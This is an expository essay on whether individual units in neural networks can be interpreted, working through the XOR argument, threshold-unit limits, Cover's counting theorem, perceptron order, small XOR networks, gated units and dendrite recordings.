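# What the limits of single neurons imply for reading individual units in neural networks

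## Units, features and the argument from XOR

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or a photograph, into an output through layers of small arithmetic elements called units. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each unit computes. Training leaves no record of what these numbers are for, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work it out. Those in its mechanistic branch study the internal parts of a trained network and their effects on behaviour, as well as its inputs and outputs.

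The most direct method is to describe the units one at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two groups did this by hand in 2015 and 2016 with networks that process text. The groups found units that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation.

Two older results seem to tell against the method. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular networks can represent, and the result people remember is that a single unit of the classical kind cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Then in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can represent a concept by a pattern over many units. (The history is less one-sided than it looks: in other work of the same year Hinton showed that networks learn such patterns, and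 the individual units in them encoded recognisable properties of the concepts.)

These results suggest an argument that if one unit is too weak to compute even XOR, and the interesting contents of a network are spread across many units, then describing units one by one seems hopeless. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what a unit is and what counts as describing one.

### From a unit to a transformer

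A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the nonlinearity:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias, g the nonlinearity and a the unit's activation. A common choice of g is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The threshold unit, which is older and cruder, outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If such a unit has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1, it computes "or" when the threshold is 0.5 and computes "and" when the threshold is 1.5.

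A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs, each with its own weights. The list of their activations is the layer's activation vector. For example, a layer of three units might have the activation vector (0, 2.1, 0.4) on one input and (1.3, 0, 0) on another. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Strictly, a unit is one entry of a hidden layer's activation vector, after the nonlinearity. Most of the literature calls this a "neuron", but that word is better kept for brain cells. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the same definition and excludes other numbers inside a network, such as the entries of a layer's output.

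Most present-day language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Each layer of the transformer changes it twice, both times by addition. An attention block adds information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block adds the result of a computation on the current position alone. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

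h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The units are inside the MLP block. Each unit i has a row of input weights, and the block uses them to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. The nonlinearity turns that sum into the activation aᵢ. Each unit also has an output vector oᵢ, as long as the residual stream itself. The block multiplies every output vector by its unit's activation and adds the lot into the stream (biases aside):

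MLP(h′) = a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₙoₙ

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) interprets a unit's input weights as detecting how strongly the stream's current contents match a learned pattern, and its activation as setting how much of its output vector is added back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these two operations "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. It also notes that an MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so a stream of 4,096 numbers would go with about 16,000 units in every layer. Some newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant in which a unit's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through a nonlinearity.

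The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which gives a reason to look at individual units. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this by considering a network with no nonlinearity, only two weight matrices in a row. Inserting a rotation between the matrices and then undoing it leaves the outputs unchanged, so any rotated set of axes would serve as well as the individual units. If a unit-by-unit nonlinearity sits between the rotation and its reversal, the outputs are no longer preserved. The architecture then singles out the units as axes, giving the layer what researchers call a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because the layers only add to it and take weighted sums from it. A privileged basis makes it more likely that single units mean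 something, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". A direction is a fixed pattern of weights over all the units of a layer, and the network may store a feature's value along it. A single unit corresponds to a direction with all its weight on that unit. A small example, adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows how features, directions and units can differ.

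Take a layer of two units that represents two features, "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". Each feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. In arrangement A the French direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0, 1). In arrangement B they are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is the same pair turned through about 53 degrees. (The negative entry requires a nonlinearity that can output negative numbers, which ReLU cannot.)

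| Text | Arrangement A (unit 1, unit 2) | Arrangement B (unit 1, unit 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, no dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French, no dog | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| English, with a dog | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| French, with a dog | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

In A, unit 1 is the French feature. In B, unit 2 has an activation of 0.8 on a French text without a dog and 0.6 on an English text with one, so a person who looked at unit 2 alone would find it active for two unrelated reasons. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. B still holds the same information as A. Multiplying B's first activation by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives 1 for both French texts and 0 for both English ones. In the last row, for instance, 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.

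Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system, since a rotation can create or remove them without changing how separate the features are. Networks need superposition when features outnumber dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, and no rotation can eliminate the polysemantic responses.

### What it takes to read a unit

A person reads a unit by giving it a description that predicts when it is active and what its activity does. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the description "blue" fits a unit's inputs if its activation is large and positive whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. They also ask that changing the activation by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related content. The description could fit the unit's inputs but not its effects if nothing later in the network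 used the unit's activation.

The standard tool for checking effects is ablation, in which the experimenter overwrites an activation during a run and measures how much the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Ferrando and colleagues caution that setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state far from any it normally enters, which makes the result harder to trust.

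Two other tools work on whole layers. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to recover a feature from all of a layer's activations at once. In arrangement B above, the weights 0.6 and 0.8 are a probe for French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope these directions will be easier to describe than the units. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't require anyone to name a feature in advance.

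None of these tools yields an explanation by itself. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. At the lowest level, a feature has only been detected in the activations. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the account correctly predicts the results of changes that were not used to build it. Researchers often explain a particular behaviour with a circuit, a small set of units or learned directions whose connections account for the behaviour. People who argue that reading units cannot *explain* a network presumably have the upper levels in mind, though they seldom say so.

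### The argument in steps

With these terms the inference from XOR can take an exact form.

1. One threshold unit computes only linearly separable functions of its inputs.
2. Networks need features that are not linearly separable functions of the raw input.
3. So a network must spread those features over several units.
4. Nobody can learn what a network spreads over several units by reading the units singly.

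Conclusion: reading individual units cannot explain a network.

A yes/no function is linearly separable when a line, or a plane or hyperplane if there are more than two inputs, can divide its "yes" inputs from its "no" inputs. XOR is the standard example of a function that is not. *Study of a New Neuron* credits Minsky and Papert with this result and with the remedy, a two-layer network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) starts from the same fact and examines a question it leaves open, how a given two-layer network implements XOR. Within a limit on the complexity of the formulas, the paper counts 56 logical recipes that compute XOR.

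A photograph of a white cat on a black rug and its negative, a black cat on a white rug, illustrate step 2. Their pixel-by-pixel average is a uniformly grey picture, so any weighted sum of pixels that exceeds a threshold on both photographs also exceeds it on the grey one. A threshold unit connected directly to the pixels therefore cannot output 1 for both cats and 0 for the grey picture.

Step 3 moves from what one unit can compute to where a network keeps the result. Other writers reach the same conclusion by a different argument. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), named after the hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, argues that a network with more independent concepts than units cannot give every concept an orthogonal direction. Concepts therefore often take up several units, and units often serve several concepts. This argument depends on a shortage of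 units rather than on XOR, so it would hold however powerful each unit was.

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) make the fullest case for step 4 in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*. If each feature had its own unit, they write, interpreting a network would simply mean working out the role of each unit. If any group of units might jointly encode a feature, every subset of the layer becomes a candidate. Ten units have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. They illustrate this with text on a computer screen, where the hardware uses eight bits together to represent each letter. The illustration is good but slightly awkward for step 4, because one of the eight bits has a meaning of its own, separating capitals from lower case among the unaccented letters. Their definition allows for this, since a unit in a distributed code may also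 be individually meaningful.

Views close to this conclusion are common. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) holds that a one-to-one match between units and properties is "in no way guaranteed". Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the evidence does not justify a general belief that units represent individual aspects of what the network models. He extends the point to sets of units and whole layers, which the argument from XOR does not address. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that researchers in the field generally believe units do not make an interpretable basis for analysis. They attribute the many methods that replace units with learned directions to this belief, and then test it.

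Some of the four steps could be wrong even if the others are right. Step 1 is a mathematical claim about threshold units, which transformers do not use, while step 4 is a claim about what people can find out. The sections below examine each step, starting with the mathematics.

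## What a single threshold unit can and cannot compute

Step 1 of the argument is a theorem with a short proof. Take a threshold unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ. It outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute XOR, these numbers must meet one condition for each of the four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
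| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

More training can't remove this limit. *The XOR Problem*, an online textbook chapter with a similar proof, trains such a unit with the classical learning rule, which adjusts the weights after every mistake. After 100 passes through the four inputs, the unit still made four mistakes per pass. A threshold unit can get at most three of the four answers right, for example by computing "or".

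The result also has a geometric proof. If the four inputs are the corners of a square, the weights and threshold define a line, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = θ, and the unit outputs 1 on one side of it. A threshold unit can therefore compute exactly the linearly separable functions, provided that inputs on the line count as "no", as they do in *Linear Separability*, a later chapter of the same textbook. XOR's "yes" corners lie at the ends of one diagonal and its "no" corners at the ends of the other. No line can separate them, because the point where the diagonals cross, (0.5, 0.5), would have to lie on both sides of it.

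In arithmetic, the crossing means that (0,0) + (1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1). *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) restates a theorem that equal sums like this are the only obstacle for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A threshold unit can compute such a function unless some collection of "no" inputs, repeats allowed, has the same sum as an equally large collection of "yes" inputs. The cat photographs in step 2 follow the same pattern, since a photograph and its negative add up to twice the grey picture.

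### How rare separable functions are

With two inputs the only exceptions are XOR and its complement, "both or neither". The exceptions soon take over. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of n inputs, and a Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists how many of them are separable:

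| Inputs | Boolean functions | Linearly separable | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 | under one in a trillion |

Mathematicians settled the growth for large n only recently. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proves that the number of separable functions approaches 2 × (2ⁿ − 1 choose n), where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Specifying one of these functions therefore takes about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits. For 100 inputs that comes to about 9,476 bits, while specifying an arbitrary Boolean function of 100 inputs takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, roughly 10³⁰. (The formula needs large n. At nine inputs it is still about 85 times too high.)

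These counts concern functions defined on every corner of a cube. A unit inside a network may encounter far fewer patterns than that, and they need not be corners. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers the more general case. Take N points in a space of d dimensions, in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label the points "yes" or "no", the number that a hyperplane can separate is

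S(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

The proof adds one point at a time. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out for hyperplanes through the origin, and a threshold simply acts as one more dimension. Consider a separable labelling of the points so far. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes exactly through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so S(N, d−1) labellings extend in two ways, and

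S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1)

For example, a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points in a plane if the points are not all on one line. If the three points are on a line, a single cut can separate only 6 of the 8 labellings, failing on "yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, no". The sum, 8 + 6 = 14, is the number of separable functions of two binary inputs.

A threshold unit with d inputs can produce any labelling of d + 1 points in general position. For 2(d + 1) such points it can produce exactly half of the labellings, and when d is large the share falls steeply from nearly all to nearly none around that number. A unit with 4,096 inputs from a residual stream could produce every labelling of 4,097 such points and half the labellings of 8,194. A unit with two inputs cannot compute XOR because four points are one too many for it to produce every labelling. With a third input and the four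 points in general position, it could produce all 16 labellings, which matters for what linear probes can recover from a layer.

Reed and Marks (1999) state the theorem's assumptions in *Neural Smithing*. The points must be in general position, which the corners of a cube are not, because each face puts four of them in one plane. For three inputs the formula gives 128 separable functions when the true number is 104, and for four inputs it gives 3,882 instead of 1,882. The half-way mark also applies to random labels. Real labels usually depend on where the points are, and a hyperplane can separate two distant clusters however many points they contain. Reed and Marks also warn that with fewer than about 2d points, a unit will probably separate the data even when the function behind the labels is not separable.

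### Order and parity

Minsky and Papert studied something stronger than a single unit connected to the raw inputs. Their perceptron has a first stage of partial predicates φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which are fixed yes/no functions that each depend on some of the inputs. A single threshold unit then combines their outputs with weights α₁, α₂ and so on:

ψ(x) = 1 when α₁φ₁(x) + α₂φ₂(x) + … > θ

The machine can have any number of partial predicates, and each can be any function of its inputs. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, from the same online textbook, defines the order of ψ as the smallest k for which such a machine can compute ψ with no partial predicate depending on more than k inputs. Constant functions have order 0, and the functions of order 1 are the remaining linearly separable ones. XOR is not linearly separable, but a single partial predicate can compute it from both inputs, so it has order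 2.

Parity extends XOR to n inputs and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order n, the largest order possible. The following argument shows why, and with n = 2 it is the same as the XOR proof. Suppose every partial predicate in a machine ignores at least one input. For any predicate φ, choose an input it ignores and pair the 2ⁿ patterns that differ only in that input. Each pair contains one odd and one even pattern, and φ has the same value on both, so its totals over all odd patterns and all even patterns are equal. The same is then true of the weighted sum. But to compute parity, the weighted sum must be above θ on every odd pattern and at or below θ on every even one. Since there are equally many of each, the odd total would have to be larger. A machine that computes parity therefore needs at least one partial predicate that depends on all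 n inputs.

*reading perceptron book*, a chapter-by-chapter account, reconstructs the book's own proof, which is different. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so averaging a parity machine's weights over all reorderings gives another machine that computes parity. After averaging, the weighted sum is a polynomial in the number of active inputs. As that number goes from 0 to n, the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times, so its degree must be at least n.

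Later work described these limits using polynomials instead of machines. The threshold degree of a function is the least degree of a polynomial in the inputs that is positive when the answer is yes and negative when it is no. It equals the order, because any partial predicate on k inputs can be rewritten as a sum of products of at most k inputs. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ has the right signs for XOR. *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009) traces the formal study of threshold degree to Minsky and Papert. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* gives a new proof of another of their results, that a polynomial for parity on n inputs needs all 2ⁿ possible products as well as degree n, which means 1,024 terms for ten inputs.

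Parity has the highest possible order, but most functions also have a high order. Anthony (2026) proves in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that almost every function of n inputs has an order, or threshold degree, of n/2, rounded up or down when n is odd. A randomly chosen function of 100 inputs almost certainly has order 50. "Or", "and" and majority vote are useful functions, but they are very unusual in having order 1.

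### What *Perceptrons* proved and what people took from it

The 1969 book *Perceptrons* also applied this method to pictures. One of its main examples is connectedness, meaning whether the black pixels of an image form a single figure. *reading perceptron book* reports that the order of this predicate grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of pixels, so no fixed limit on the size of the partial predicates works for images of every size. A small step-by-step program, however, solves the problem while storing only two locations at a time.

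The theorems in *Perceptrons* concern machines with a single threshold unit that combines partial predicates of limited size. They do not limit what networks with several layers of threshold units can compute. *Perceptrons* also suggests that extending the work to more layers would prove sterile, but presents this as an intuitive judgement that others should test.

A single threshold unit that takes the raw inputs directly can't compute XOR, but a perceptron as the book defines it can, since a machine of order 2 computes XOR with one partial predicate. People nonetheless remember the book as proving that perceptrons can't compute XOR and so ending research on neural networks. The second part of that story assumes that a network can't compute what a single unit can't. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, the essay's writer recalls hearing the story for the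 first time and needing a few minutes to design a two-layer network for XOR. The writer then noticed that one unit can compute NAND ("not both"). Any Boolean function can be built from NANDs, so networks of threshold units can compute every Boolean function.

Researchers of the time knew that several layers were more powerful than one but, as Reed and Marks explain, they lacked a well-known and effective way to train them. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* notes that the decline in funding and interest after 1969 had several causes. Mikel Olazaran argues in *Social Studies of Science* that the proofs came to be read as the end of neural networks in large part because symbolic AI, the rival programme based on explicit rules, was becoming an established field with its own resources and authority. Papert (1988) made fun of the standard history in his essay *One AI or Many?*, calling it a "romantic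 story" with fairytale resonances.

The argument from XOR is about understanding rather than computing, but it similarly draws a conclusion about a whole network from the limits of one unit. We can see where this inference fails by checking small networks by hand.

### Two networks for XOR

Both networks have two inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. In the OR/AND network, the hidden units compute "or" and "and". In the "but not" network, they compute "first but not second" and "second but not first".

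| Network | Unit | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR/AND | hidden 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | at least one input is 1 |
| OR/AND | hidden 2 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR/AND | output | 1, −1 | 0.5 | hidden 1 is active and hidden 2 is not |
| "But not" | hidden 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | the first input is 1 and the second is 0 |
| "But not" | hidden 2 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | the second input is 1 and the first is 0 |
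| "But not" | output | 1, 1 | 0.5 | either hidden unit is active |

Running the four inputs through each network gives these activations:

| Inputs | OR/AND: hidden units | "But not": hidden units | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

*The XOR Problem* presents a variant of the OR/AND network that replaces AND with NAND and reverses the sign of one output weight to match.

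All six units have plain descriptions, and each output unit has two. For example, the output unit of the OR/AND network detects "or" without "and" in its own inputs, and it is active exactly when one raw input is 1 and the other is 0. It is an ordinary threshold unit whose activation is the XOR of the raw inputs.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a threshold unit is limited to separable functions of the inputs it receives, and the output unit receives the hidden activations. In the OR/AND network, the two inputs for which XOR is 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both produce the hidden pattern (1, 0). Only three hidden patterns occur, and by Cover's theorem a line can separate any labelling of three points in general position, so one line separates (1, 0) from the other two.

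Step 3 concluded that a network must spread features like XOR over several units. That is true of computing XOR, but not of representing it. In a layered network of threshold units, one hidden unit isn't enough to compute XOR, because the output unit could only copy it, reverse it or ignore it, and the result would still be separable. (If the output unit also received the raw inputs, a single hidden unit for "and" would be enough, with the output unit computing x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND > 0.5, which is another form of the XOR polynomial above.) But a single unit after the first layer can represent the result. If the network had more layers, that unit would be in a hidden layer, and a person reading that layer would find a unit for XOR. Similarly, the theorem doesn't rule out a unit in a later layer that responds to both cat photographs and ignores the grey picture. All of this applies to threshold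 units, and some other nonlinearities let a single unit compute XOR from the raw inputs.

### Reading the units together

The hidden layer of the "but not" network is a counterexample to step 4, the claim that nobody can learn what a network spreads over several units by reading them one at a time. Neither hidden unit determines XOR by itself, because when "first but not second" is 0, XOR may be 0 or 1. Yet the separate descriptions of the two units, together with the output weights, explain the function completely. The output is 1 when the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

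The weights are essential to this, because two hidden units that compute "or" and "and" could belong to a network for any of eight functions, one for each way of labelling the three hidden patterns. For instance, changing the second output weight from −1 to 1 turns the network for XOR into a network for "or". Reading a unit includes saying what its activity does as well as when it is active, and in these networks what it does depends on the output weights. Step 4 would be correct if reading a unit meant only saying when it is active. The description "active when both inputs are 1, and then prevents the output" covers both for a single unit, the "and" unit in the XOR network.

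The unit descriptions also contain information that the network's behaviour doesn't. The two networks give identical outputs on all four inputs, so testing from outside can't tell them apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts these among many logical recipes for XOR. Ablation does tell the networks apart, in ways the unit descriptions predict. Setting the "and" unit to zero in the OR/AND network leaves a network that computes "or", which differs from XOR only on the input (1, 1). Setting the "first but not second" unit to zero in the other network leaves "second but not first", which differs from XOR only on (1, 0). An account that correctly predicts the effects of such interventions meets the highest of the six standards of Shi and colleagues.

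A high order does not prevent such a reading. Parity of n inputs has order n, but n hidden units are enough to compute it. Hidden unit k, with every weight 1 and a threshold of k − 0.5, is active when at least k inputs are 1. The output weights alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1, and the output threshold is 0.5. If three inputs are 1, the first three hidden units are active and the output unit's sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four active inputs, the sum is 0. The OR/AND network is this design for n = 2. A theorem in the book provides another example. Suppose the inputs are divided into equal groups A, B and C. One hidden unit detects "more of A than of C is active", a second detects "more of B than of C is active", and the output unit computes "and". Each hidden unit computes a function of order 1, yet the order of their conjunction grows without limit as the groups get larger. Order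 measures how many inputs the partial predicates must combine when one threshold unit computes the output from them. A network with a hidden layer of threshold units can compute functions of high order and still be easy to describe.

These examples have few units, and somebody chose the weights to keep the descriptions short. Most Boolean functions don't allow that. A threshold unit with n inputs has a capacity below n² bits, so the weights of a network with H hidden units and one output unit can specify at most n²H + H² bits. Specifying an arbitrary function of twenty inputs takes 2²⁰ bits, about a million, so almost every such function needs more than 840 hidden units. Most of those units would probably have no description shorter than the list of their weights.

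## Single neurons that can compute XOR

The proof that a threshold unit can't compute XOR also covers every unit whose activation never falls as its weighted sum rises, including ReLU units. Suppose an activation above some cutoff counts as "yes" and one below it counts as "no". The "yes" inputs are then exactly those whose weighted sum is beyond some value, so they all lie on one side of a line or hyperplane. No line separates the inputs for which XOR is true from those for which it is false.

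A unit that applies a continuous function to one weighted sum can escape this limit and compute XOR if, and only if, the function rises in one place and falls in another. Such a function must have a peak or a dip. With a peak, the weights and bias can be set so that the weighted sum is at the peak when exactly one input is 1, to one side of it when neither is, and to the other side when both are. A threshold on the output just below the peak's height then gives XOR. If the peak has a flat top, the two one-input sums can go at its two ends. With a dip, the threshold goes just above the lowest point, and outputs below the threshold mean "yes".

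### Dips, products and waves

SiLU, a widely used nonlinearity, does change direction. It is defined as SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Much like ReLU, it is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. As z increases, SiLU falls to its lowest value, about −0.28, at z ≈ −1.278, and then rises. The table shows how a SiLU unit and some other units respond to two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The values come from simple calculations, not from a trained network.

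| Unit | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiLU(−1.278x₁ − 1.278x₂) | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| SiLU(−2x₁ − 2x₂) | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| (x₁ − x₂)² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SiLU(x₁ − x₂)·(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1 − cos π(x₁ + x₂))/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the activation is below −0.23 exactly when XOR is true. Weights of −2 leave a wider gap between the true and false cases. An output threshold unit with weight −1 and threshold 0.23 completes the first row's network, which needs only one hidden unit, whereas a layered network of threshold units needs two. SiLU has no upper limit but never goes below −0.28, so a network that stored XOR in this dip below zero would have to work with small differences in activation.

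The square in the third row gives XOR exactly. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, (x₁ − x₂)² equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is the XOR polynomial from the previous section without its constant. A quadratic unit can multiply any two of its inputs before it adds up the results. A cut on a polynomial of degree 2 can only compute functions of order 2 or less, so a quadratic unit cannot compute parity of three inputs, which has order 3, just as a threshold unit cannot compute XOR. A quadratic unit with 4,096 inputs would also need about 8.4 million weights for its products and squares.

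The unit in the last row uses a wave, which lets it compute functions of arbitrarily high order. With n inputs, all with weight 1, the same formula gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are active and 0 otherwise, so one unit can compute parity of any size. The previous section used n threshold units for this. However, the wave unit is sensitive to small errors in its weights. If 100 inputs are active and every weight is 1% too large, the weighted sum is 101 instead of 100 and the answer flips.

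A single complex-valued unit, whose weights may be complex numbers, can also compute XOR. If each input is coded as −1 or 1 and the weights are 1 and i, the sum x₁ + ix₂ falls in a different quadrant of the complex plane for each of the four possible inputs. The unit computes XOR by answering "yes" in the second and fourth quadrants, where the real and imaginary parts have opposite signs, so it is in effect testing the sign of the product x₁x₂.

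### Gated units

Gated units in current language models, such as those in Llama 3, also compute products. Each unit takes two weighted sums of its inputs, u and v, and has the activation SiLU(u)·v. If both sums are x₁ − x₂, the activation is 0.73 when only the first input is 1, 0.27 when only the second is 1, and 0 when the inputs are equal. Any threshold between 0 and 0.27 then gives XOR.

The two unequal values add up to 1, which is no accident. Take a second gated unit with the signs of both weighted sums reversed. Because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the activations of the two units always add up to the plain product:

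SiLU(u)·v + SiLU(−u)·(−v) = u·v

A pair of gated units can therefore multiply any two weighted sums exactly. For XOR, the second unit's activations are 0.27 and 0.73, and the pair outputs 1 in both "yes" cases.

Even a gated unit with quite different weights behaves somewhat like XOR. SiLU(u) has the same sign as u, so the unit's activation is negative exactly when one of the sums u and v is negative and the other is positive. This makes the activation ambiguous. It is about 2.8 when u = 1 and v = 3.8, and also when u = −1.28 and v = −10, although both sums have changed sign. SiLU(u) never falls below about −0.28, so two negative sums produce a high activation only if v is large and negative. Whether this happens depends on the weights and the inputs.

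### Recordings from human dendrites

*A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) traces artificial units back to a simplified brain cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. The textbook version of a brain cell is essentially a threshold unit. Signals arrive at synapses on the cell's dendrites, its branching extensions. The resulting voltages add up on their way to the soma, or cell body, and the cell fires a spike if the total crosses a threshold.

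Real dendrites are less passive because they contain voltage-sensitive channels that can produce spikes in the dendrite itself. Stingl and colleagues explain that inputs usually have to coincide to set off such a spike. Two inputs that are each too weak alone can therefore trigger one together, which resembles AND more than XOR.

Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found dendritic spikes that respond differently to strong input. They used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 27 people with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count the work among the first direct electrical recordings from dendrites of human cortical neurons. Gidon's team placed one electrode at the soma and another on the dendrite, injected steady currents of various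 strengths and recorded the voltage at both.

Far enough from the soma, the current often triggered spikes that began in the dendrite. Blocking calcium channels with cadmium abolished these spikes, but blocking sodium channels did not. An ordinary spike at the soma has nearly the same height however strong the current is. The calcium spikes were tallest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank as it increased. In 12 dendrites, the height fell roughly exponentially, with a mean decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. At that rate, a spike has about 37% of its maximum height when the current is 39% above threshold, and about 8% when the current is twice the threshold.

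The effect on the cell's output was less regular. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes did not trigger spikes at the soma. Gidon and colleagues also examined 12 cells in which repeated dendritic spikes did trigger spikes at the soma. In four of these, a stronger dendritic current reduced firing at the soma. One of the four fired when the dendritic current was 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when it was smaller or larger. When current was injected at the soma instead, the same cell fired more as the current rose.

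These recordings show the response to a single graded input. The curve changes direction, as the mathematics requires, but the experiments did not include two separate inputs that could each be on or off. Gidon and colleagues got XOR from a computer model of the cell. They made the model's calcium spikes shrink as observed and added two groups of 25 excitatory synapses, pathways X and Y, to the same part of the dendrite. Either pathway alone produced a full dendritic spike, and both together produced a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored its height.

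Even in the model, Gidon and colleagues describe the neuron as a network of coupled logical operators, in which the dendrite with calcium spikes computes XOR while the soma computes "and" or "or". If the soma computes "or", the cell still fires when both inputs are on, so its output is not XOR.

Later accounts often merge the recordings with the model, and so does Gidon's own abstract, which describes the spikes as enabling dendrites of human neurons to classify inputs that are not linearly separable. Stingl and colleagues write that the calcium spikes "actually reproduce" the XOR operation, and *Local processors*, a review of active dendrites and artificial intelligence, describes the spikes as able to implement XOR within one dendritic branch. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, are more careful,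 first describing the recordings and then attributing the XOR operation to the model.

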